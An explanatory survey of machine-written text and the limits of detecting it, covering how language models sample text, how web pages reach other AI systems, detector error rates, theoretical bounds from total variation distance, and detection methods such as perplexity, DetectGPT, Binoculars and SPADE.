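# AI-written text that misleads other AI systems, and whether it can be told from human writing

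## Machine-written text and the systems that read it

Machine-written text is text worded by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It was rare on the public web before late 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of the pages an automated crawler can reach contained text that a model had generated or edited. Other AI systems read these pages too. Developers train new models on them, search assistants fetch them to answer questions, and companies use models to score and rank documents.

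This raises two problems. One is whether anyone can tell machine-written text from human text. The other is what happens when text misleads the AI systems that process it, whether or not its author meant it to. Both depend on how a language model produces text.

### How a language model writes

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text, a definition that *Express Your Doubts* (2025) traces to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. Nobody could list the probability of every possible text, so the model builds up a text's probability token by token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

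Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use a toy example to show how tokens are made. In the string abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab. Replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing that with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight. The same procedure, run on a large body of English, expands a set of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

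Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A program generates text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the probabilities for the next token. The user's prompt supplies the opening tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The train to Leeds was", and the model gives "late" a probability of 0.6, "cancelled" 0.3 and "empty" 0.1. About six runs in ten will continue with "late". Every later probability depends on the word drawn, so the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

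Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) describe the usual adjustments in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, "late" rises to 0.78 and "empty" falls to 0.02; at T = 2, "late" falls to 0.47 and "empty" rises to 0.19. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, "empty" gets a probability of zero, so the system cannot produce any text that continues with it.

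How repetitive a model's writing is depends heavily on its settings. Dubois and his co-authors took 2,000 human texts with matching prompts and had one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write 37 versions of each under different settings. Among other things, they measured how many words a text runs, on average, before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The human texts ran about 95 words. The model's ran 28 at a temperature of 0.5, 121 at a temperature of 1, and more than 15,000 at 1.3, by which point the output was nonsense.

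A model, its prompt and its settings together define one probability distribution over texts, and changing any of them defines another, so "ChatGPT's writing" is not a single thing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) compares such a distribution to a lottery in which every possible essay holds some number of tickets. It adds that the odds also depend on the model's version, its hidden instructions, any further training and any later revision.

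### Three routes into another model

The first way a web page can reach a model is through training, in which a program shows the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the tokens that came next. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual amount as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying the public web for years and gives the copies away. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages, and Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 crawl alone contained 2.2 billion. Nearly half of the pages in a typical month are in English. The archive excludes pages that require a login, so it lacks a lot of social media.

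Developers filter the archive before training on it. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) lists nine public training collections that start from Common Crawl, including C4, Dolma and FineWeb. They compete on how they filter it by language, remove duplicates and score quality. For example, a crawler might copy a recipe blog in the spring. If the blog passes the filters, a model learns from it and a year later gives cooking advice based partly on the blog, without visiting it.

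A page can also reach a model through retrieval, when somebody asks a question. If a user asks a chatbot whether a restaurant opens on Mondays, the system searches the web and gives the model the question and the text of a few pages, and the model writes an answer from them. Retrieval does not change the model itself, so later answers can be right once the restaurant corrects its page, whereas an error from training stays until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

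OpenAI uses separate crawlers for the two routes. GPTBot gathers text for training, and OAI-SearchBot is used to decide which sites can appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A third program, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can therefore admit the search crawler and block the training crawler, but not every company makes this possible. Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, sorts crawlers by purpose. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, gives its figures for June 2026: 52% of crawler requests were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, and over 36% came from crawlers that mix training with search or other uses. Cloudflare has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but it is also one of few companies able to measure this traffic.

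The remaining route is judging, in which somebody gives a model a text and asks for a score, a ranking or a yes or no. A recruiter's software might ask a model to rank eighty cover letters, and the recruiter reads the top ten. The model can affect who gets an interview without repeating a word of any letter. Judging also happens inside the training route. Some of the quality filters that developers run over Common Crawl are models that score pages, so a text may need a high enough score from one model before another can learn from it.

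### What counts as machine-written

Researchers have no agreed definition of the machine-generated text that detectors look for. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare three published definitions. Crothers and colleagues include any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended, which would include a student's own essay after a model had corrected the commas. Kumarage and colleagues define it as the output of a neural language model. Wu and colleagues also require the text to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which would exclude gibberish from the same model.

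Wording is probably the most workable basis for distinguishing machine-written from human text, because it is a detector's only input. Text is machine-written if a language model produced its wording, and AI-assisted if a person and a model each supplied part of the wording. Text that a person wrote and a model only corrected is still human text.

Schnell describes several writers who are good test cases for this definition. One drafts an essay alone and asks a model to correct the grammar, and the result is human text. Another accepts an outline from a model but writes every sentence. This is also human text, although a teacher who set the essay to find out whether students can structure an argument may feel cheated. Someone else supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and reconstructs every paragraph. The result is AI-assisted text as long as some of the model's wording survives,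 and there is no sharp point at which that wording is gone. The definition is based on who supplied the words, but a school or a publisher may care more about who had the ideas.

Regulators have also had trouble separating AI-written from AI-assisted text. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code to accompany the European Union's AI Act, proposed separate categories for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. It classed a model's summary of a human text as AI-assisted, whereas a test based on wording would classify that summary as machine-written. The next draft, in March 2026, dropped the two categories (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The distinction also affects how to interpret published figures, such as the 24%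 from Visokay and colleagues, which includes pages that a model only revised.

### Two kinds of error

A detector is a program that takes a finished text and estimates whether a model wrote it. Two rates measure its errors. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags as machine-written. The false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it does not flag.

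Suppose a university tests a detector on 200 essays that students wrote under supervision and 50 that a model wrote. The detector flags 4 of the students' essays and misses 10 of the model's. Its false-positive rate is 4 in 200, or 2%, and its false-negative rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. It classifies 236 of the 250 essays correctly, so its accuracy is 94% even though it misses one machine-written essay in five. Geng and Poibeau likewise object that 85% accuracy means 15% error, and that readers can't tell from that figure alone how much of the error falls on innocent writers.

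Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold means that the detector flags less human writing by mistake but misses more machine text. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the false-negative rate at the same threshold.

Both rates also depend on how the testers defined AI-written text. Flagging a grammar-corrected essay counts as a success if they labelled such essays "AI" and as a false positive if they labelled them "human". Schnell argues that a detector can score very well against labels that have little to do with what its user wants to know.

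### Origin and deceptiveness

Even a detector that made neither kind of error would show only who or what wrote a text, not whether the text misleads. People often confuse the two, perhaps because "fake" can mean either machine-written or misleading.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested separately whether classifiers could detect false text and whether they could detect machine-written text. They gave Grover, an early model built to write news, CNN articles with a question about each, and had it write one-sentence answers. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand as true or false. The true answers represented an honest user who keeps only accurate output, and the false ones represented a dishonest user of the same model. A classifier trained on examples of both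 could tell false answers from true ones 71% of the time, whereas classifiers of the same type could detect a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy.

In a companion test, the researchers took human-written articles from *The New York Times* and made them false by adding or deleting "not" and other negation words. The classifier was right 53% of the time with two such changes per article, barely above chance, and only 65% of the time with ten.

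Schuster and colleagues' explanation is that people tend to write differently when they lie, while a model's style stays the same whether its claims are true or false. The 71% result suggests that falsehood did affect the style slightly. But the classifier had seen the dishonest user's earlier work, and it performed very poorly without it. The models date from 2019 and were weak by current standards. It would be surprising if false claims were easier to detect from the style of better models. Human volunteers did better when they were allowed to look things up.

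Four cases show how far apart origin and deceptiveness lie:

- A model writes an accurate summary of a town council's minutes. A perfect detector flags it, correctly, and the reader has lost nothing by trusting it.
- A model writes a report of a bridge collapse that never happened. The detector flags this too, and the flag looks the same as the one on the council summary.
- A person invents the bridge collapse. The detector passes the report as human, which is the right answer, and the report is exactly as false. Schuster and colleagues mention the longest-lived known hoax article on Wikipedia, many of whose "facts" were true ones slightly altered.
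- A website serves crawlers page after page of random filler. It makes no claim that anyone could believe, so in the ordinary sense it does not lie. It can still mislead a program that collects training text, by passing for a page worth keeping. And if a simple word-shuffling script produced it, neither a person nor a language model chose the wording.

European law now distinguishes, though indirectly, between whether AI wrote a text and whether anyone checked its content. Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the EU have had to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, no label is necessary if somebody holds editorial responsibility and either a person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. A spell-check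 is not enough to qualify for this exemption.

### Different readers

The filler case suggests that what counts as misleading depends on the reader. Text misleads a person when it makes them believe something false. It misleads a detector when the detector assigns it the wrong origin, a search system when the system retrieves a bad page and repeats it, and a training pipeline when the pipeline keeps text that damages the model or teaches it something untrue. Text that misleads one of these readers may not mislead another.

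The volunteers in the 2019 experiments had trouble recognising machine-written falsehoods, though a classifier easily found machine-written sentences. Detectors can also miss machine text that people would recognise. Under some of the settings that Dubois and colleagues tried, detectors that had been almost perfect nearly always ranked machine text as more human than human text. Several common detectors treat more surprising text as more likely to be human, and nonsense is very surprising, so gibberish can probably get past one of them without fooling any human reader.

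Whether a text reaches a search system or a training set sometimes depends on site access rather than on the writing. If a site blocks OpenAI's search crawler but admits GPTBot, a fabricated review there will not feed ChatGPT's search answers, however convincing it is, but it may still end up in a training set. A forged post behind a login may deceive thousands of members and never enter Common Crawl.

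## Whether human and machine text can be told apart in principle

Even the best possible detector makes mistakes if people and models sometimes write the same text. How often it does so depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the probability distributions of human and machine text. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no text can come from both. Researchers have used it to argue both that detection must eventually fail and that it is almost always possible.

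### The smallest possible error

Suppose that people and a model answer party invitations in only three ways, with these probabilities:

| Reply | Person | Model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sounds good!" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "I would be delighted to attend." | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Sorry, I can't make it." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To get the total variation distance, take the difference between the two probabilities for each text, add up the differences and halve the sum. Writing H(x) for the probability that a person writes text x, and M(x) for the probability that the model does:

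TV = ½ × Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

For the replies, this distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. It is also the largest difference, over all sets of texts, in how often the two sources produce a text from the set. Here the difference is largest for the set containing only the "delighted" reply, which the model writes 40% of the time and people write 20% of the time.

Schnell gives an imaginary detector every advantage: it knows both distributions exactly, and the text is equally likely to come from either source. Its best rule is to choose whichever source is more likely to write the text in front of it. It is then wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the text, so text x adds half the smaller of H(x) and M(x) to the average error. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b − |a − b|), and each distribution sums to 1, so the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV. That gives:

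smallest average error = (1 − TV) / 2

At TV = 0.2, the best detector's error is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. For the party replies, the best detector answers "model" for the delighted reply and "person" for "Sounds good!", and guesses on the apology. It wrongly flags 35% of the human replies and misses 45% of the model's, so its average error is also 40%. More training data or a better program could bring a poor detector's error closer to 40%, but never below it, because the wording contains no further information about who wrote it.

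Telling human and machine text apart without error requires a total variation distance (TV) of 1, which means that a model never writes anything a person might write. Similarly, certainty about a single text requires that only one of them could have written it. The model is twice as likely as a person to write "I would be delighted to attend", so the sentence is evidence of machine authorship, but a person could have written it too.

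Nobody can calculate the total variation (TV) distance between human and machine text for real prose, because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are 10^1200 possible texts of 300 tokens. Detectors can, however, provide a lower bound. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a classifier has accuracy a on an equal mix of human and machine texts, TV is at least 2a − 1. Accuracy of 95% therefore means a distance of at least 0.9 for texts of that kind. A classifier that does no better than chance shows very little, because a better one might succeed.

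### A limit at every threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of machine texts that a detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, as the detector's threshold varies. The area under this curve (AUROC) summarises the detector's performance in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

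Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on this area. The texts that a detector flags form a set, and no set can show a larger gap between the two sources than TV. So at any threshold:

share of machine texts caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

The share caught also cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that these two conditions allow is:

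AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A university that accepted false flags on 1% of human essays could catch at most 21% of machine-written ones. For it to catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, the distance would have to be at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues construct pairs of distributions that reach the limit, but other pairs fall short of it. The best detector for the party replies has an AUROC of 0.63.

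### The argument that detection must fail

The case against detection combines this limit with a prediction about models:

1. As language models improve, the distribution of their text approaches the distribution of human text.
2. The distance between the two distributions limits every detector.
3. Detection must therefore fail in the end.

Sadasivan and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that detection will probably get harder as models become more powerful.

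The limit is a theorem, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection to applying it. A computer does not draw tokens truly at random; it uses a formula that starts from a number called a seed. For a given prompt, a model can therefore write only as many texts as there are seeds, and a person would almost never write one of them, so TV is, strictly speaking, close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which is not computationally feasible if whoever runs the model picks it at random. The limit therefore still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that could run in a reasonable time.

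The prediction that models approach human text is much less secure. Sadasivan and colleagues present it as an assumption and support it with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial texts of three tokens and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and kept only the sequence of groups. The measured distance between model text and web text fell as the models grew. But merging tokens can hide differences and cannot create them, so the real distances were at least as large as the measured ones and may not have fallen in the same way.

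The gap between machine and human text should shrink during the first stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. A perfect predictor would reproduce the distribution of its training text. But chatbot developers then train the model further to give useful answers, a stage GPT-2 did not have, and this may make its prose less typical of human writing. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that helps people with moderate English to write. If it works well, it writes better than they do, and therefore differently. They add that developers may want a model to use less prejudiced language than people use, which would also keep the two kinds of text apart. These arguments rest on what developers want, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure how far the later training moves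 a model from human prose.

Sampling settings can also make a model's text differ from human text. Top-p, which removes the least likely tokens at each step, would make even a perfect imitator detectable. Suppose that a model matched human probabilities exactly and that top-p removed tokens with a combined probability of 5% at each step. The model would never use a removed token, and a person would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of avoiding them all in a 100-token text. A detector with access to all the probabilities could flag every such text that contained no removed tokens, which would catch all the machine text and wrongly flag 0.6% of the human text. Real detectors do worse because they have neither the prompt nor the exact probabilities, and anyone running a model can turn top-p off.

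The distance between human and machine text also depends on what users ask for. Geng and Poibeau observe that detectors mostly look for what models write in response to common, direct prompts, which is only part of what models can write. A model's usual style could be easy to recognise even if its imitation of a tired student is not. The distance can also shrink as people pick up phrases from models. Geng and Poibeau expect it to shrink but not disappear.

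The developer of a general assistant would probably not try to match the full range of human writing, including its mistakes and dull passages. Somebody who wants to avoid detection has a much better reason to try, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect that attackers could train models to imitate a particular group of people. The prediction is therefore more plausible for deliberately disguised text than for ordinary chatbot answers.

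A steady fall in the distance would show that detection must fail only if the distance approached zero. If it levelled off at 0.6, the best detector would have an average error of 20%. That is too high for accusing a student, but the detector could still be useful for sorting web pages.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit for a single text but point out that an investigator often has more than one. A social media account may have hundreds of posts. They show that if the distributions of single human and machine texts are a distance δ apart, on the order of 1/δ² independent texts from the same source are enough for reliable detection.

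The proof works by counting posts. A distance of 0.2 means that some set of texts makes up a share of the model's writing 20 percentage points larger than its share of people's writing. Suppose 60% of the model's posts fall in this set and 40% of a person's. Out of 150 posts, about 90 of the model's and 60 of the person's would be in the set, so a detector can flag any account with more than 75. With n posts, the chance of misclassifying an account is at most e^(−nδ²/2), which here is e^(−3), or 5%. The true chance in this example is below 1%; the bound is higher because it has to hold for every pair of distributions at that distance. Halving the distance quadruples the number of posts needed, so at δ = 0.1 the same guarantee takes 600. The guarantee is possible at any distance above zero, given enough posts.

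The paper also states that the best detector always reaches the limit on AUROC. The party replies are a counterexample, since the best detector for them reaches only 0.63, but the 1/δ² result does not depend on this claim. In the paper's experiments, detection improved with more passages. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when it judged one passage at a time and 0.97 when it judged two from the same source. The machine text came from GPT-2, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

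Applying the result to a single essay by treating each sentence as a sample overstates the evidence, because the sentences are not independent. Each one continues from the last, and the topic determines much of the vocabulary. If a student's decision to write formally makes one sentence look machine-written, it will probably do the same to the next forty, so together they provide little more evidence than the first alone. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment.

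Chakraborty and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for dependent sentences. It groups sentences by topic and uses a number ρ, from 0 to 1, for how strongly each sentence depends on earlier ones about the same topic. Dependence increases the number of sentences the guarantee requires, and the increase grows with the length of the text. With δ = 0.2 and topics of ten sentences each, the guarantee holds only if ρ is below about 0.11. Above that, adding more topics of the same kind never restores it. Detection may still be possible, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

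The two results are compatible, as Schnell explains. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens to a fixed amount of text as the distance shrinks, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much text is enough when some distance remains. At a distance of 0.2, the average error is at least 40% on one post but can be below 5% on 150 posts. Detection is therefore harder for a teacher with one essay than for a platform with an account's whole history. If new models halved the distance, the platform would need four times as many posts to keep the same guarantee.

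Schnell describes another way to get more evidence, which is to question the writer. Unlike someone reading a finished essay, an interviewer can choose each question in light of the previous answer and look for questions that a person and a model would answer differently. Mathematically, the interviewer is searching for the questions that make the distance between human and machine answers as large as possible.

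### Rewriting toward a human target

Some tools already reword machine text to make it look human. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* whether repeated rewriting could completely eliminate the difference between machine and human text.

Their model fixes a text's content and its number of sentences, n, and assumes a finite list of acceptable phrasings for each sentence. Every combination of phrasings is one version of the text. At each step the process picks a sentence at random and draws a new phrasing for it, using probabilities from a language model that scores the whole text. A separate rule accepts or rejects the change. The parameter β controls how strongly the process favours versions the language model scores as likely. At β = 0 it has no preference, and raising β strengthens the preference, much as lowering the sampling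 temperature does.

By the theorem, if accepted changes can lead from any version to any other, the distribution of the rewritten text converges over many steps to a target that depends only on the scoring model and β, not on the original text. The upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor with each step, but that factor can be so close to 1 that progress is very slow.

In the simplest case, the score of a text is the sum of separate scores for its sentences, and the process accepts every proposed change with the same probability, τ. After k attempted changes:

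distance from the target ≤ n · exp(−τk/n)

This is because a sentence no longer depends on its original wording once the process has rewritten it. The formula gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one sentence has never been rewritten. For a text of 20 sentences, with half of all proposals accepted, 240 attempts give 20 × e^(−6), or about 0.05. If the target really were human writing, the best detector would then be wrong at least 47.5% of the time. For the first 119 attempts, the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no useful limit on a probability.

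Ponde and colleagues assume that a single value of β, the shared human parameter, makes the target identical to the human distribution for every subject. They acknowledge that training the scoring model on human text does not ensure this. If no such value exists, the rewriting still converges, but to another machine distribution, which could be far from human writing. The theorem is therefore weak support for the prediction that machine text will become indistinguishable from human text, because it assumes that a suitably adjusted language model can match human writing exactly.

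The assumption that the set of paraphrases is finite and connected is also strong. The process cannot split, merge or reorder sentences, and every combination of phrasings has to make sense and keep the meaning. In real prose, the wording of one sentence limits the wording of others. If paraphrasing one sentence changes a woman's name to "the surgeon", "she" in the next may become unclear.

The process also requires samples of human writing. With the shared parameter, the samples are only used to estimate β, and the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Ponde and colleagues also prove a version without the shared parameter, but it requires human texts with the same content as the text to be rewritten, and the number of texts required grows with the number of possible versions. A text of twenty sentences, each with three possible phrasings, has about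 3.5 billion versions. The paper contains no experiments. Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduces detection rates in practice, but that does not show that the rewritten text has reached the human distribution.

### Many kinds of human writer

In their basic form, all of these results compare a model with a single human distribution. Schnell argues that no such distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write from different distributions, and the same person writes differently in different genres. A general-purpose detector has to work for all of them. It could distinguish a model's text from the average writer's very well and still fail to distinguish it from some individuals' writing.

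Garland considers a university that receives one essay from each student and does not know how that student normally writes. For any student, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed that student's false-positive rate by at most the distance between the student's writing and the model's. This is the inequality behind the limit on AUROC, applied to one writer at a time.

Suppose that 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the model, and that the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays. Its false-positive rate for those students must be at least 75%. If 10,000 students each submit an essay they wrote themselves, at least 750 of the 1,000 students in that group will be falsely flagged. If a university instead requires that no student have more than a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, and the closest student is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can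 catch at most 6% of machine-written essays.

Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that close to a model. The bounds show what would follow if some did. How close students come probably depends on the assignment. Garland expects student and model writing to be more alike in a 500-word summary of a set article and, for most students, less alike in a reflection on personal experience.

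A similar bound applies to groups. A detector's average false-positive rate for a group is at least the share of machine texts it catches minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and the model's. If the detector catches 90% and the distance is 0.5, it must wrongly flag at least 40% of the group's texts. If a group uses a narrower and more predictable range of words, its writing may overlap more with a model's, which could explain why some detectors have wrongly flagged second-language writers so often.

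However, a group's pooled writing can be closer to a model's than any one member's writing is. If half the students in a group always write curtly, the other half always write effusively, and a model does each half the time, the pooled distance is 0 but each student's distance from the model is 0.5. A detector can use that difference only if it has information about the student's usual style, which a single anonymous essay does not provide. This is a reason to collect earlier samples of a student's writing, which Garland recommends along with other changes to assessment.

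Garland concludes that no improvement in detectors can remove this barrier. That is correct for a document of a given length, but a longer document can increase the distance. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies a single text of growing length whose tokens depend on each other, and compares one model with a class of human writers. It also allows for editing by giving each token some probability of coming from an arbitrary source instead of the model.

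They find the exact share of tokens that editing must affect before it can defeat every detector. For each human writer in the class, they use the largest ratio, over all contexts and tokens, of the model's probability of choosing a token to the writer's. If r is the smallest of these values across writers, the share is 1 − 1/r, or one half when r = 2. Once editing affects at least that share, the edited text can have exactly the same distribution as the text of the writer whose value is r. Below that share, there is a test whose false-positive and false-negative rates both fall toward zero as the text gets longer, even for the worst-affected writer. Unedited machine text is therefore always detectable at some length, unless the model writes exactly like one of the people in the class. Adding more kinds of writer can lower r but never raise it, so diversity still makes detection harder.

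The result assumes a simplified model of writing in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and any token that the model might use in a given context is one that every human writer might use there too. The test also requires knowledge of the class of human writers and the amount of editing, which Li and colleagues say is generally unavailable. The theorem does not specify how long a text must be for the errors to become acceptably small, so a teacher cannot use it to determine whether a 500-word essay is long enough.

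## How detectors judge a text

Schnell's ideal detector uses the exact probabilities that a person and a model would each write a given text. Real detectors don't have these probabilities and have to use a substitute. Some use the probabilities of whatever language model is available, others are trained on labelled examples, and human readers rely on what they have read before.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. A detector runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

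perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L))^(1/L)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a string probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. One divided by their product is 128, and the fourth root of 128, about 3.4, is the string's perplexity. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, one divided by their product is 40,000 and the perplexity is about 14.1. A detector that flags strings with a perplexity below 8 as AI-written would flag only the first string.

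Machine text tends to have low perplexity because a model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability, and other models trained on similar text assign them a high probability too. Researchers were already using this as a test in 2019. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

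Perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether AI wrote a text, mainly because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising to anyone who knows the request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear side by side. Their scoring model gave the passage a perplexity well above the average for human text.

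Detectors can make the opposite mistake with famous documents, labeling human writing as AI-generated. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which models have seen in training and can predict very well.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

The next detectors asked whether a text was more probable than similar texts. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, tested a passage in three steps:

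1. Blank out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and have a second model fill the gaps. Do this 100 times to get 100 slightly different versions.
2. Use the suspected model to calculate the log probability of the original and of every version.
3. Subtract the versions' average from the original's log probability, and divide by the versions' standard deviation.

If the original has a log probability of −200 and the versions average −212 with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 2.4. A high score suggests machine text because a model's own text is thought to sit near a peak of the model's log probability, where almost any small change makes the text less likely. Human text is usually not at a peak, so a change can raise or lower its probability. The method is called a curvature test because the score approximates how sharply the log probability curves downward around the text.

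DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles continued by five open models, compared with 0.83 for average log probability. But it needed about a hundred extra model runs per passage. It also worked best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and OpenAI did not provide these for ChatGPT.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed DetectGPT's rewriting step. It compares each token's log probability with the expected value across all the tokens that could have appeared in its place. If the model continues "The train to Leeds was" with "late" at a probability of 0.6, "cancelled" at 0.3 and "empty" at 0.1, the expected log probability is −0.90. "Late" is above that at −0.51, and "empty" is well below it at −2.30. The method adds up these differences across the text and divides the total by its expected standard deviation. All the numbers come from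 one run of the model, so a test that took DetectGPT 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT 4 minutes.

Machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages around 0. The researchers had to use smaller stand-in models to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. On that text, the AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

The machine score of 3 is higher than sampling alone would produce. If a model drew tokens according to its unadjusted probabilities, and the detector used that same model, the average score would be zero, because the expected value is calculated for this kind of draw. Something must have made likely tokens even more common, such as a sampling setting that removes unlikely ones or the later training that chatbots receive. This may partly explain why Dubois and colleagues could make near-perfect detectors fail by changing the settings.

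Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models to deal with the capybara problem. It divides the log of the text's perplexity by the log of its cross-perplexity. The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, to the other, which gives an estimate of how surprising any continuation would have been at those points in the text.

The string with a perplexity of 14.1 has a log perplexity of 2.65. If its log cross-perplexity is 3.5, the ratio is 0.76. Binoculars flags the string as machine-written because the ratio is below its threshold of 0.901. The words are odd, but less odd than expected from the context. If the log cross-perplexity is 2.0, the ratio is 1.32 and the string passes as human. Four tokens are far too few for a real test. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.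 In Hans and colleagues' tests, the method caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones, without any training on ChatGPT's output.

### What came after Binoculars

These results have not held up well on other models and collections. Geng and Poibeau cite a test where Binoculars scored an AUROC of only 0.55 on text from Claude, though it reached at least 0.88 on several other models. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) retested the older methods on EvoBench and RAID, two collections of human and machine text. The percentages are the shares of machine text caught when 5% of human text is wrongly flagged.

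| Method | EvoBench AUROC | EvoBench caught | RAID AUROC | RAID caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.82 | 49% | 0.78 | 8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.74 | 30% | 0.67 | 25% |
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 33% | 0.72 | 37% |
| SPADE | 0.98 | 93% | 0.96 | 84% |

Jiang and colleagues developed SPADE, so they had a reason to want the older methods to do poorly. Still, plain average log probability had a higher AUROC than both of its successors. On EvoBench's harmful texts, which are short, every method that needed no training had an AUROC below 0.58.

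SPADE is designed to make up for the missing prompt. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains two "soft prompts", sets of adjustable numbers that take the place of a written prompt, one for machine text and one for human text. To judge a text, SPADE calculates the text's log probability after each soft prompt and flags the text if the machine prompt makes it sufficiently more likely than the human prompt does. Training requires labelled examples, but as few as 500 pairs from one family of models were enough for SPADE to beat the other methods.

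Other researchers have kept the older tests but changed the model they use. Glimpse (2024) makes Fast-DetectGPT usable with proprietary models by estimating the probabilities that their developers do not disclose. ImBD (2025) fine-tunes Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model to assign higher probabilities to machine-style text. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it detected 69% of machine text on EvoBench but only 23% on RAID, so its training generalized poorly.

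### Learning from matched pairs

To build a trained classifier, developers show a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjust it until it predicts the labels. They don't need a formula for what makes text look machine-written. But the network can learn the wrong difference. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the machine examples are essays, it may learn to tell reviews from essays.

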